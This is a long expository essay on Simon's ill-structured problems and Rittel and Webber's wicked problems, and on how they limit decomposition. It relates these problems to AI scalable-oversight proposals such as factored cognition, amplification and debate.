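# Ill-structured and wicked problems as obstacles to decomposition

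## What decomposition requires of a problem

Decomposition means solving a problem by splitting it into subproblems, solving those and combining the answers. Firms, engineers and programmers use it routinely, and several proposals since about 2018 for supervising advanced AI depend on it, but it does not suit every problem. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) used the term "ill structured" for problems that lack, to a greater or lesser degree, a definite test for solutions or a fixed set of states and moves to search. He thought that most real-world problems are of this kind. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973) made a stronger claim about public policy problems. They called these problems "wicked" and wrote that they have no definitive formulation and no point at which a planner has finished.

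### Five steps and an invoice

Goel and Pirolli (1989) report in *Motivating the Notion of Generic Design within Information-Processing Theory* that researchers in the 1960s noticed a common sequence in the design methods of the day: explore and decompose the problem and work out how the components connect, solve the subproblems in isolation, then combine the partial solutions. This sequence leaves out where the problem statement comes from and how to tell whether the result is good. Adding these makes five steps, each of which relies on assumptions.

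1. Formulate the problem. Someone can write down, before the work starts, everything a solver will need to know.
2. Divide it. The problem has parts that hardly depend on one another, and the person dividing it can find them without having solved it first.
3. Solve the parts. Each part is small enough for whoever receives it, and an answer stays good whatever the other solvers find.
4. Combine the answers. There is a rule for combining, and whoever applies it needs only the answers and can ignore the work behind them.
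5. Test the result and stop. There is a test that someone can actually carry out, and the problem itself supplies a stopping rule, meaning a criterion for when the work is done.

All five requirements are met when a clerk adds up a builder's invoice of a thousand lines, each a quantity times a unit price. The problem statement is complete, and nothing on line 700 will change what "the total" means. The clerk can divide the lines in almost any way, for example into twenty blocks of fifty for twenty colleagues. Each colleague can add up fifty products without knowing what the building is, and no subtotal depends on another. The total is s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀, so the clerk needs only the twenty subtotals. The clerk can test the result by adding the lines again in a different order, and the job is done when the two totals agree and every line has been included exactly once. Mistakes are also easy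 to contain. If block seven is off by 40 euros, the total is off by 40 euros, and recounting those fifty lines corrects it.

Step 2 fails for this division of the invoice if the supplier takes 10 per cent off any item of which the customer buys more than a hundred. The colleague with block seven can then no longer price the bolts on line 312 without knowing how many bolts the other nineteen blocks contain. The clerk can easily fix this by sorting the lines by item and giving all the bolts to one person. A discount on the grand total would cause no trouble, because the clerk could apply it at the end. Whether a problem decomposes therefore depends partly on where one cuts it, and finding a good cut takes some knowledge of how the parts interact.

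The size of a problem matters little for decomposition. An invoice of a million lines needs more clerks than a short one, but the method is the same. Rittel and Webber call a problem "tame" if its mission is clear and people can recognise its solution, however hard that solution is to find. Their examples include working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves.

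### Factored cognition and the checking of AI work

The most ambitious use of decomposition applies it to thinking itself. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to delegate reasoning, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question, but can delegate up to a hundred tasks to very fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has fifteen minutes. Each copy can then have a hundred assistants of its own, and so on. The first layer adds 25 hours of thought, the second 2,500 and the third 250,000, which is more than a century of full-time work. Yet nobody thinks for longer than fifteen minutes, so nobody has time to learn the whole problem.

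Each copy must therefore receive a self-contained subproblem, which a person can solve without knowing the larger problem it comes from, just as a colleague can add up lines 301 to 350. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can do hard thinking tasks by recursively breaking them into small subproblems of this kind. Ought tried this with human volunteers in several ways, including a relay of programmers. Ought describes the tasks slightly more loosely, as "mostly independent". The word "mostly" matters because the dispute is largely about how much context a subproblem can need before the scheme stops working.

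CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, lists three properties of a good decomposition: the splitting can be repeated until the pieces are simple; the pieces are independent; and their solutions combine into a solution of the whole. These correspond to steps 2, 3 and 4, but the list omits formulating the problem and knowing when to stop. The chapter's running example is summarising a book by summarising its paragraphs, then its pages, then its chapters. Even here the pieces are only approximately independent, and CeSIA concedes that parts may not always be independently solvable. For example, a reader who sees only one paragraph of chapter two cannot know that a letter mentioned there decides the plot in chapter thirty.

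AI developers care about this because somebody has to tell good work from bad to train or supervise an AI system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons why people fall behind: an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or may operate outside the reviewer's expertise. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work too difficult for them to judge directly. Decomposition is attractive here because if every piece is right, and the way of combining the pieces is right, then the whole is right. This reasoning always holds for the invoice. Someone who could never check the whole may still be able to check a piece. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counts task decomposition as a core strategy for scalable oversight, but notes that empirical validation remains limited.

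*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the best-known proposal, iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by asking copies of an AI model a series of subquestions and combining the replies. The developers train the model to give the combined answer on its own, then repeat the process with the improved model. The method is meant for work "beyond human scale", such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network, where a person can neither demonstrate a good answer nor recognise one.

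Their worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. They split it into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, then split those further, down to waiting times and interest rates. They acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgements, for instance about which risks a city should accept. This matters for what CeSIA calls fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Splitting such a task can produce pieces that are easy to judge while moving the disagreement into step 4.

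Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. They used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program did the dividing instead of a person. Amplification learned these tasks almost as quickly as direct training on the right answers did. This result applies to steps 3 and 4 when somebody has already supplied a correct division.

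HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of amplification: a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) introduced recursive reward modelling, which divides up the evaluation of a piece of work instead of the work itself. If an AI system has written a novel, for example, helper systems trained on narrower tasks summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, so that a person can decide how good the book is. The method assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

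The third idea is debate. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The judge follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. In the invoice example, one agent would claim a total and a sum for each half, the other would name the half it disputes, and the first would split that half again. After about ten rounds, they would be disputing a single line, which the judge could check by multiplying one quantity by one price. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a large bound. The method depends on the halves adding up to the whole and on the judge being able to settle the last small claim. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is generally harder than refuting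 a lie, but they treat this as an empirical question. Their first experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier was given six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The evidence has advanced less since then than one might expect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still describes the support for debate as mainly theoretical. It also finds that process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, do well in mathematics, where a step has its own answer that someone can verify. Open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such answers. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this sort in production.

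Some researchers already look for ways around the requirement. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that do not decompose easily by leaving the task whole and dividing the supervisors by expertise. Their labels rule answers out instead of picking the right one. In programming, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes, in what it labels as opinion, that people stop judging each code change and instead judge the decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy, since these are short, stable and far fewer.

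### Where the objection comes from

Doubts about the first and last steps go back to the early years of AI. In 1961 Marvin Minsky described well-defined problems as those that come with a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable (step 5). *On fugues and functionalism* (2020) recounts that Minsky gave no positive account of ill-defined problems and that the psychologist Walter Reitman supplied one in 1964 and 1965.

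Reitman's main evidence was a record of a composer writing a fugue. Around 1960, he and the pianist Marta Sánchez tape-recorded the composer thinking aloud at the keyboard over at least five sessions, producing a 150-page transcript. The only requirement was that the end product be a fugue, which Reitman called an open constraint, meaning one that leaves much unspecified. The composer added further constraints as he worked, a process Reitman called constraint proliferation. For example, he tried a countermelody and dropped it at once because it repeated his theme, an objection he could not have had before he had a theme. A single case cannot show how common this pattern is, but it does show a competent person completing a task whose first step nobody could have written out beforehand.

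Reitman also described problems formally, as a start state, an end state and a transformation from one to the other, and sorted them by how much information each of the three contains. According to Goel and Pirolli's summary, all three are incompletely specified in design problems. "Make a paper airplane", for example, doesn't specify what paper to use, what sort of airplane to make, or whether to fold or cut. Reitman had first tried to fit the composer's behaviour to the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw that looked for moves to reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. Important parts of the behaviour did not fit, so he built a different program, Argus, which could drop a problem when an interesting idea about something else came up.

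In 1969, Newell instead defined ill-structured problems as those for which a solver has only weak methods. These are general-purpose procedures, such as trial and error, that require little knowledge of the problem but give little assurance of a good result.

Simon built on both men's work. He listed six criteria for a well-structured problem and argued that no sharp boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. An architect designing a house works on one small, well-structured piece at a time, while the job as a whole stays ill structured. Simon wrote that good practice is to divide the task into components as nearly "self-contained" as possible, but that even then later work is apt to undo earlier solutions. He still saw no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of problem solving, and suggested that the two kinds of problem may differ only in how much knowledge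 could turn out to be relevant.

Writing about freeways, school curricula and street crime, Rittel and Webber criticized the textbook procedure of systems engineering, which has separate phases for understanding a problem, gathering information and working out a solution. With a wicked problem, they argued, "one cannot first understand, then solve". Several of the ten properties they gave for such problems concern people more than information. Many parties have an equal claim to judge a policy, their values differ, and none has the power to set the rules for deciding what is correct.

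Both papers argue from cases rather than experiments, and they point to different remedies. If ill structure comes mostly from a solver's limited capacity and knowledge, as Simon held, more problems should become tractable as AI improves. Greater capability helps much less when the difficulty is that people disagree about what would count as an answer. The useful question is therefore which of the five steps fails for which problems, and whether anything can repair the failure, rather than just whether hard problems decompose. Sorting the lines by item repaired the failure for the discounted invoice, but the repair for a fugue or a transit system is much less obvious.

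## How Simon's ill-structured problems become well structured piece by piece

Simon opened his 1973 paper by complaining that "ill structured" is a leftover category, like "unidentified flying object". People had defined it only as whatever isn't well structured, and nobody can show that such a category is empty while one unexplained case remains. He wanted to describe these problems in their own right and then ask whether the AI methods of the day could already deal with them. He held that a solver makes only one small part of a problem well structured at a time. If so, the solver keeps formulating and dividing the problem throughout the work, instead of doing both first.

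### The six criteria

A problem space is the set of states, moves and goals in which a solver represents a problem. For a sliding-tile puzzle, the states are the arrangements of the tiles, the moves are the slides and the goal is the finished picture. Simon thought a formal definition of a well-structured problem was impossible, so he listed criteria that a problem can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

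1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every other state that the solver may reach or consider.
3. The problem space can also represent the moves, both the legal ones and any others the solver might consider.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent everything the solver could learn about the problem.
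5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the problem space predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon said that what is practicable depends on the solver's computing power and patience. The criteria therefore describe a problem and a solver together, and a faster computer can make the same problem better structured. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2015) describes a case that fits this well. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced a checkers program that can never lose. The proof took hundreds of computers nearly two decades because the pieces can be arranged in about 500 billion billion ways. Although the rules of checkers had not changed, a test for good play that was possible only in principle in 1973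 can now be carried out.

None of the six criteria requires a problem to have parts that can be solved separately, so a well-structured problem can still be hard to divide. The connection with decomposition comes from what a solver does when a problem does not meet the criteria.

### Proofs and chess games

The first three criteria closely match what the General Problem Solver needed as input: a test for the solution, a vocabulary for describing states and a set of operators for changing them. Simon tested the idea that any problem someone can give to such a program is well structured, using two of the most favourable examples he could find.

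The first was finding a proof in formal logic. A mechanical proof checker satisfies criterion 1, and criterion 5 is no obstacle because there is no outside world to predict. Criterion 4 is harder to meet. The obvious problem space holds the formulas that the logic's grammar allows, but a good prover may also reason about the logic from outside, draw up a truth table, or copy the plan of another proof because the two theorems look alike. Simon did not think these methods required a human being, since computers had already used some of them. But they require a solver that can bring in resources nobody listed at the start, which a strict reading of criterion 4 rules out.

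The strict reading is a handicap, because a theorem that is hopeless in the original problem space may be easy in another. When people said that the theorem provers of 1973 lacked ingenuity, Simon replied that ingenuity, whatever it is, generally involves breaking criterion 4. The choice of problem space also complicates dividing a proof among several solvers, because a division made in the original space could produce ten lemmas that are each harder to prove than the whole theorem would be in a better representation.

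His second example was chess, which also strains criteria 1 and 5. Every position has a best move in principle, but no player can work it out for most positions. A program therefore uses an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is, and picks the move with the best score. This gives the program a definite test, but strictly speaking it is a test for a different game, in which "winning" means getting a high score. The highest-scoring move can still lose the real game. The score is also a forecast of play on a real board, where the opponent often does something else. A player can't take back a move there, as they can in analysis, so each reply from the opponent sets a new problem.

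Simon concluded that chess is well structured "in the small", while a player considers a single move, but ill structured over the course of a game. Rittel and Webber's example of a tame problem, forcing checkmate in five moves, is chess in the small. Simon thought such problems seem definite mostly because people confuse an idealised problem, meant for a solver with unlimited power, with the problem that a limited solver actually faces. He considered it only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

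### Designing a house

An architect who uses a standard plan has a fairly well-structured job. The architect in Simon's main example is trying to be creative, and at the start this job meets almost none of the criteria for a well-structured problem. There is no definite test for a good house. Nobody could list all the structures and materials the architect might consider, which include geodesic domes, camel hides and ice. There is no set order of work either, since the architect can begin with the floor plan, the façade or a list of needs. Predictions about how a design will perform are also unreliable. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

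The client supplies a few facts, such as the size of the family and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 to get a more believable figure. The architect then starts to fill in the problem from memory. The task of designing a house brings to mind the lot, the number of storeys and the type of frame. "House" expands into a floor plan and a structure, "structure" into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and "utilities" into plumbing, heating and electricity. The architect doesn't need to consider the requirements for each component until work on it begins.

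When the architect reaches the heating, for example, he or she can recall or look up an indoor temperature of 70 degrees Fahrenheit, a lowest expected outdoor temperature of −5, and the rate *k* at which the proposed sheathing loses heat, in British thermal units (BTU) per hour for each square foot and each degree of difference. If the walls have an area of *A* square feet, the heating must replace the *k* × *A* × 75 BTU lost through them each hour. With illustrative values of *k* = 0.1 and *A* = 3,000, this comes to 22,500. Anyone can check the calculation without knowing what the house looks like. The architect could not have stated this problem at the start, because no sheathing had been proposed yet.

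Two processes take turns here. One is a problem solver of the General Problem Solver type, which works in the current problem space. The other, which Simon called a "noticing and evoking mechanism", recognises familiar features in that space, in the drawings and models or in the outside world, and fetches whatever memory associates with them. As an algorithm, the whole process looks roughly like this:

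1. Put the few goals and constraints that are known into the current problem space.
2. Pick a component and search for a design that satisfies the constraints now in the space.
3. Keep watching the problem space, the drawings and the outside world for features that memory recognises.
4. When a feature is recognised, interrupt the search and add what memory supplies: a constraint, a subgoal or a new source of alternatives. This may replace something already in the space.
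5. Return to step 2 with the changed problem space.

The loop needs no master plan, since it could run entirely on if-then rules, with the finished parts of the design triggering the next ones. It also has no definite stopping point, because the architect can test the finished design only against the requirements that come to mind during the test.

Information from outside enters the loop the same way as information from memory. A robot's internal picture of a room leaves out most of the detail, and its forecasts of its own actions are inexact, so it must keep revising its problem as it moves. Taking in such information is much harder than searching a memory, however, because the robot's designer chooses the format of the memory but not of the world.

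### A battleship and fourteen departments

Simon expected some readers to find this account fanciful, so he compared it with Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 description of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his staff first state in general terms what speed, range, guns and armour they want. The Director of Naval Construction then draws up several provisional schemes with estimates of size and cost. He must know something about gunnery, engines, signalling and much else, or the specialists will reject his schemes when their turn comes.

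Once the Sea Lords have agreed on the general lines, the naval constructors sketch the hull. The engineers place the engines, shafts and funnels, and the ordnance department places the guns and magazines. These three departments must agree before the torpedo and electrical departments join in. The people responsible for boats, anchors, wireless and navigation join later. About fourteen departments have a say in the final arrangements. The long-term memory here is spread among groups of experts, and "evoking" a piece of it means calling in a department.

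Murray thought the hardest stage came near the end, when the requirements turned out to overlap and the ship could not have the best of everything. The departments then met at round-table conferences and agreed on the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value. Simon remarked that each small phase of the work looks quite well structured, although the whole process meets none of his criteria for a well-structured problem. The navy differed from the lone architect mainly in that it took more trouble to avoid losing early requirements.

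This is decent evidence that organisations divide ill-structured work into more manageable pieces, but weaker evidence that the pieces are self-contained. The constructors, engineers and gunners did not solve their parts in isolation, since each needed to know where the others wanted to put things. The claim that each department faced a well-structured task is also an inference, because neither Murray nor Simon reports watching the engineers at work. Murray was describing an administrative procedure, and Simon wrote that one can "visualize" the experts sitting down to their subproblems.

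### Why he thought no new mechanism was needed

The alternation between solving and evoking follows from the assumption that the solver is a serial processor, which takes in a few items at a time and produces a few results. If it has a very large memory, nearly all of that memory is irrelevant at a given moment, but any small part could become relevant later. The solver is effectively working on only the small part that is relevant now, and that part keeps changing. Simon concluded that any problem will appear ill structured to such a solver. The same is true if the solver has a small memory but keeps receiving information about the real consequences of its actions.

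Simon argued that collecting all the relevant knowledge at the start in a single fixed problem space would not stop the problem from appearing to change. The solver would have to store the knowledge in another part of its memory and still find the right item at the right time. To an observer, its attention moving from item to item would look exactly like a changing problem.

Simon described a simple chess program to show that his argument also covers supposedly well-structured problems. Each of the program's rules links a feature of the position to a move worth considering. An evaluator looks ahead from these moves, and an updating routine records both players' moves. Only a few rules apply in any position, so the program's effective problem space is small and changes with every turn. The program is in the same situation as the architect, apart from the amount of knowledge involved.

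Simon therefore suggested that well-structured and ill-structured problems may differ only in the amount of relevant knowledge. If so, methods that work in large, well-structured domains should extend to ill-structured ones. He pointed to programs that were already fifteen years old. One chess program had separate move generators for goals such as king safety and control of the centre, each activated by features of the position. The General Problem Solver could plan in a simplified version of a problem and then try out the plan in the full version. Such programs lacked a very large memory that could keep changing the problem space, and he expected research on stored knowledge and robots to supply it.

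The argument shows that a large memory is enough to make a problem look ill structured, but it does not rule out other causes. Reed discusses a puzzle that requires hardly any knowledge, in which people must move one match to correct the equation III = III + III. The solution is to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. Puzzles of this type were the hardest in the experiment until participants learned that two equals signs were allowed, after which they were as easy as the others. Reed counts this puzzle as ill structured because it is doubtful whether 3 = 3 = 3 is an ordinary arithmetic equation.

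Simon could reasonably reply that the missing rule is just one more piece of information, and that the puzzle became well structured as soon as people had it. But the participants could not have found the rule by searching harder, because the experimenter decided what counted. With more memory they might have thought of the second equals sign sooner, and they would still have had to ask whether it was allowed.

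### What gets lost along the way

Simon acknowledged that a solver who concentrates on one component tends to neglect its connections with the others. Suppose the architect has finished the heating and later chooses a cheaper sheathing with *k* = 0.15. The walls now lose 33,750 BTU an hour, and the heating is too weak, although nobody made a mistake in designing it. Solving one subproblem has reopened another that was already finished. According to Simon, this happens in every design process of this complexity, but he gives no figures for how often. A later section describes a model of such reopening.

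Changing the sheathing can reopen the heating design, which does less harm if the architect notices. But by then the reasons for the original design may have dropped out of the current problem space. The finished house can then violate a requirement that an earlier design met, and the final test will not reveal this unless somebody remembers to check that requirement. Other requirements may never come up. An architect who never thinks about noise between the bedrooms will not discover the problem from the plans.

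The order of the work also affects the result. An architect who starts with the façade will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms, so a difference in style can come from the order of work as readily as from a deliberate choice. In the invoice example from the previous section, by contrast, twenty colleagues could add up their blocks in any order and get the same total.

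Solvers are also biased towards the familiar. Simon observed that people fit new information into the concepts they already have, which tends to preserve the existing formulation of a problem. Reed reports a 1993 experiment that fits this observation. People who had seen example toys before designing a new one produced similar toys, even when the experimenters told them not to. A mechanism that works by recognition brings back what the solver has met before, which may not help with a new problem.

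Architects can reduce these difficulties by keeping the components nearly self-contained and by fixing some global decisions early, such as the style, so that these constrain every component. Much of the coordination is built into the order of the steps and never written down, so a newcomer, or a checker who sees only one component, would have trouble finding it. A house can also fail even though every piece passed its check, because the requirements may have changed since. Checking the pieces of an ill-structured problem therefore also means recording which requirements each piece met and returning to the piece when those requirements change.

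### Dorst's objection

In *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, the design researcher Dorst (2006) accepts that ill structure depends partly on the solver, but he thinks Simon missed the consequences. If an architect's memory and experience determine what enters the problem space, another architect with the same client will soon be working on a different problem. Each new interpretation builds on earlier ones, so the two problems become more different as the architects work. Dorst concludes that a theory of problem solving may have no single, knowable problem to start from.

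Dorst's most damaging criticism is of Simon's claim, in the house example, that the architect's ill-structured problem "soon converts itself through evocation from memory into a well structured problem". Dorst objects that nothing in the example supports this, and that it merely restates the assumption that people can solve only well-structured problems. If the conversion is a large part of the work, a complete theory has to specify how it happens, and "noticing and evoking" mostly names it. Dorst also points out that the lack of a sharp boundary between ill-structured and well-structured problems does not show that there is no difference between them.

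The philosopher Donald Schön had made a similar complaint in a chapter of *Varieties of Thinking*, edited by Howard (1990). He argued that Simon's model of design takes the problem's structure as given and does not explain how designers make and remake it. In his view, well-formed problems tend to appear late in a project, after the basic structure has settled. Schön was criticising Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, whose examples include finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional limits. The complaint is less fair to the 1973 paper, where the problem space keeps changing. It still partly applies, because the paper explains how a stored constraint comes back to the architect but says little about why one architect sees a sloping lot as an obstacle and another designs the whole house around it.

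Dorst illustrates the difference with an example from the management scholar Armand Hatchuel. A group of friends meets on a Saturday night. If they want to see a good film, they only have to choose one from those already showing. If they want to have a party, they have to work out what kind of party it could be, how to learn what they need to know, and how to decide together. Hatchuel concludes that design includes problem solving but cannot be reduced to it.

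Simon has a fairly good answer to the first part of this. "Party" can evoke music, food and guests just as "house" evokes a roof and a heating system, and the mechanism can add new goals as easily as new means. So his account covers problems whose goals are vague at first and become clearer during the work.

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) also argued that people find and formulate problems with the same processes of search and recognition that they use to solve them. His example was his 1935 student project on public playgrounds in Milwaukee. One unit of the city administration maintained the playgrounds, another ran the activities, and they often quarrelled over the budget. Economics had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. He saw no sign that anyone was reasoning this way and, on reflection, did not see how they could, since nobody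 knew how to weigh better activities against tidier grounds. He drew from this mismatch a new problem that he worked on for the rest of his career, which was how people decide when they cannot do what economic theory requires.

On this account, a new problem can arise when a prepared mind meets a surprise, and a program can imitate at least part of this. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had written KEKADA, which simulated the research strategy of the biochemist Hans Krebs. When a result violates KEKADA's expectations, the program searches for an explanation. This partly provides the description of the missing step that Dorst asks for. But Simon admitted that he had not investigated what KEKADA would need to make the Milwaukee discovery. He was also recalling the episode 52 years later.

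Dorst proposes describing design as the resolution of paradoxes, in which several requirements are each valid but cannot be combined as they stand. For instance, a product may have to be in a room when someone uses it and take up no space when nobody does. The designer resolves the conflict by redefining the situation, a step that Dorst says is likely to be strongly intuitive. He calls this a fledgling theory, and it explains the crucial step no better than Simon's does. It does, however, require a solution to be acceptable from all the relevant points of view, which in practice usually means to all the people with a stake in it. The evoking mechanism lacks this condition. An architect can draw on memory for reasons why a neighbour might object to the house, but the neighbour still has to accept it.

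### Reed's re-examination

Reed asked how well the 1973 argument had held up after more than forty years of further research. He compared studies of puzzles, insight puzzles such as the one with the matches, classroom problems and design problems. For each kind, he looked at how people represent the problem, search for a solution, use analogies and draw on schemas, which are organised memories of similar cases. He concluded that the same principles apply to all four kinds, but in different ways as problems become more ill structured. Reed had worked with Simon on a puzzle in 1975, and his article sorts existing studies rather than putting Simon's theory to a test it could easily have failed.

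Some of the studies support Simon quite directly. In a 1978 study, three experienced programmers worked on designing a program to index the terms in a book. One knew the task so well that he retrieved most of the design from memory. Another had enough knowledge to form a plan, and the third had to backtrack to correct deficiencies. How well structured the task was depended on who was doing it, as the sixth criterion implies, although three people are a very small sample.

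Experiments have also tested subgoals, the simplest form of decomposition. In one version of a puzzle, five missionaries and five cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds three, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries. People needed 30 moves on average, but only 20 if the experimenters gave them one useful intermediate state to aim for. The same kind of help made no difference in an easier version with three of each. In another experiment, some problems took longer with a subgoal because people reached it and then did not know what to do next. So even when a problem is well structured, a division that someone else provides may not help and can make the problem take longer to solve.

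The evidence on design comes mainly from a 1992 study by Goel and Pirolli. Three experts designed a post office, a bank teller machine and some technical training material while thinking aloud, and undergraduates solved puzzles for comparison. Most of the paths the undergraduates tried were wrong, and they rarely reused anything from an abandoned path. The experts kept returning to earlier modules and developing them further. How they divided the task depended more on their own decisions than on its structure, and the parts affected one another in many ways. The people differed as well as the tasks, which weakens the comparison, but the returns to earlier modules are what one would expect from Simon's account.

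They also found that the designers occasionally tried to negotiate changes to the task, either to bring it closer to their own expertise or to arrive at a better design. This is harder to fit into Simon's account. He could treat the client as part of the outside world and the negotiation as another way of obtaining constraints. However, if a solver can talk the client into a different goal, a design that passes the final test may no longer solve the client's original problem. Somebody then has to judge whether the change was an improvement, and the problem space does not contain the answer.

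Reed ends by asking whether some problems are harder than the ones he considered, and names Rittel and Webber's planning problems as possible examples. Simon's own examples also suggest that there are harder problems. Simon explained the quarrel in Milwaukee by saying that people identify with the goals of their own unit, but he conceded that this did not explain how higher levels of an organisation choose between the units. The navy did not need such an explanation, because its departments submitted their compromise to a Board with the authority to approve the ship. Rittel and Webber argued that nobody has that authority in public planning.

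## Rittel and Webber's wicked problems and their critics

Rittel and Webber wrote when many Americans were rejecting the authority of planners and other professionals. They presented the first version of their paper in Boston in December 1969, while people were protesting in the streets and in the courts about highway routes, the content of school programmes and police behaviour. They found it odd that the public was turning on the professions just when the professions were getting good at their work. They thought this was because planners had already dealt with the easier problems, such as paving the streets and supplying clean water, which nearly everyone wanted done. The remaining problems were largely about who should benefit and at whose expense, and people with different values gave different answers.

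Rittel and Webber used "wicked" to mean something like "tricky", or "vicious" as in a vicious circle, without implying bad intentions. They considered problems in the natural sciences, by contrast, "definable and separable". That is about as close as they came to discussing decomposition, so the connection between their ten properties of wicked problems and the five steps of decomposition has to be inferred.

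### Ten properties and the steps they threaten

| Property of a wicked problem | What Rittel and Webber meant | Step of decomposition at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | What a solver needs to know depends on the solution he or she has in mind | Formulating the problem |
| 2. No stopping rule | Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience | Testing and stopping |
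| 3. Solutions are good or bad, rather than true or false | People judge them by their own interests and values | Combining the answers; testing and stopping |
| 4. No immediate and no ultimate test | Consequences continue for years and may outweigh the benefits | Testing and stopping |
| 5. Every solution is a one-shot operation | Trials leave traces that nobody can undo | Solving the parts, if this involves trying them out |
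| 6. No complete list of solutions or permitted moves | Any new idea may become a serious candidate | Formulating the problem |
| 7. Essentially unique | One overlooked difference may matter more than all the similarities | Dividing it, if the planner copies the division from an earlier case |
| 8. A symptom of another problem | Every cause is itself a problem with causes | Dividing it |
| 9. Several possible explanations | The choice of explanation decides the remedy, and no procedure picks the right one | Dividing it |
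| 10. The planner has no right to be wrong | Planners answer to the people whose lives they change | None directly; mistakes at every step cost more |

The last column is an inference from Rittel and Webber's explanations of each property. Most of the difficulties come from stating the problem, choosing where to divide it and judging the result. Someone who starts with a good division and an accepted test for the result avoids most of them. Christiano and colleagues started this way in their experiments on amplification, where a hand-written program divided the problems.

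The ten properties of wicked problems are not independent, so it would be a mistake to treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. For example, Rittel and Webber derived the second partly from the first, because planners who never fully understand a problem cannot know when they understand it well enough.

### Poverty and the missing formulation

With a tame problem, someone can write down in advance everything a competent solver needs to know. Rittel and Webber thought this impossible for a wicked problem, because the facts that matter depend on what the solver is thinking of doing. In their example, a planner might define poverty as low income, and then ask whether incomes are low because the economy is weak or because workers lack skills. A planner who settles on skills needs information about schools, and must then decide where in the school system the fault lies. One who settles on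 poor health needs information about clinics instead.

Each diagnosis implies a remedy. A planner who blames the mental health services has decided to improve them. One who traces their weakness to a lack of community centres has decided to provide centres, and one who thinks the centres treat people badly has decided to retrain the staff. Rittel and Webber concluded that formulating a wicked problem and solving it are the same process. To foresee every question, the planner would have to list all conceivable solutions before starting.

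The argument that formulating a problem and solving it depend on each other is convincing. Simon's architect likewise could not calculate the heat loss until somebody had proposed a wall. But the claim that formulating and solving are identical goes too far, because a planner who knows that a district lacks community centres still has to find sites, money and people who want to come.

The poverty example also suggests how decomposition can go wrong without anybody noticing. "Retrain the therapists" is a fairly ordinary task. A college could take it on without knowing that it came from an anti-poverty programme, and an inspector could check the college's work. The work could pass every check while poverty stayed unchanged, because the planner had chosen the wrong branch several levels up.

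Rittel and Webber made a similar point about optimisation models, which search for the best plan under given constraints. Before the search can start, somebody has to decide which plans to consider, what the constraints are and how to measure performance. They regarded these decisions as the wicked part of the problem, and probably more essential than the search.

### Building a freeway to see how it works

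Rittel and Webber argue that a planner can always try to do better, because the causal chains linking parts of society have no end, so planners stop for reasons unrelated to the problem. Most work ends this way, and formal rules exist for deciding when more searching is no longer worthwhile. The lack of a natural stopping point matters more when many people share the work. If a hundred solvers each stop at "good enough", nothing guarantees that the combined result is good enough.

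The lack of a test for solutions is a more serious difficulty. Rittel and Webber argued that a policy has consequences over a practically unlimited period, and that nobody can judge it fully until those consequences end. A policy that looks successful at first may later have effects that make people wish it had never been adopted.

Rittel and Webber argued that planners cannot learn from a few failed attempts the way engineers learn from prototypes. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by then the city has spent the money and the road has permanently changed many people's lives. The effects of an experimental school curriculum likewise last into its pupils' adulthood. Any attempt to repair the damage creates a new set of wicked problems.

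Simon had also noticed irreversibility, remarking that a chess player cannot take back a move on the real board. Rittel and Webber counted chess as tame because losing a game seldom matters to anyone else, and the loser can play another. The two papers agree on the facts of chess but differ on whether the move or the game is the unit that matters.

Rittel and Webber overstated their case when they said that *every* solution is a one-shot operation. A city can close a street to cars for a month, count the complaints and reopen it. Some solutions are easier to reverse than others, and planners can sometimes choose the more reversible option. Irreversibility matters most for decomposition when checking one part requires building it, because building it can change the problem for whoever designs the next part. For example, the first ten kilometres of a freeway determine where the next stretch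 has to begin.

### Street crime and the right level

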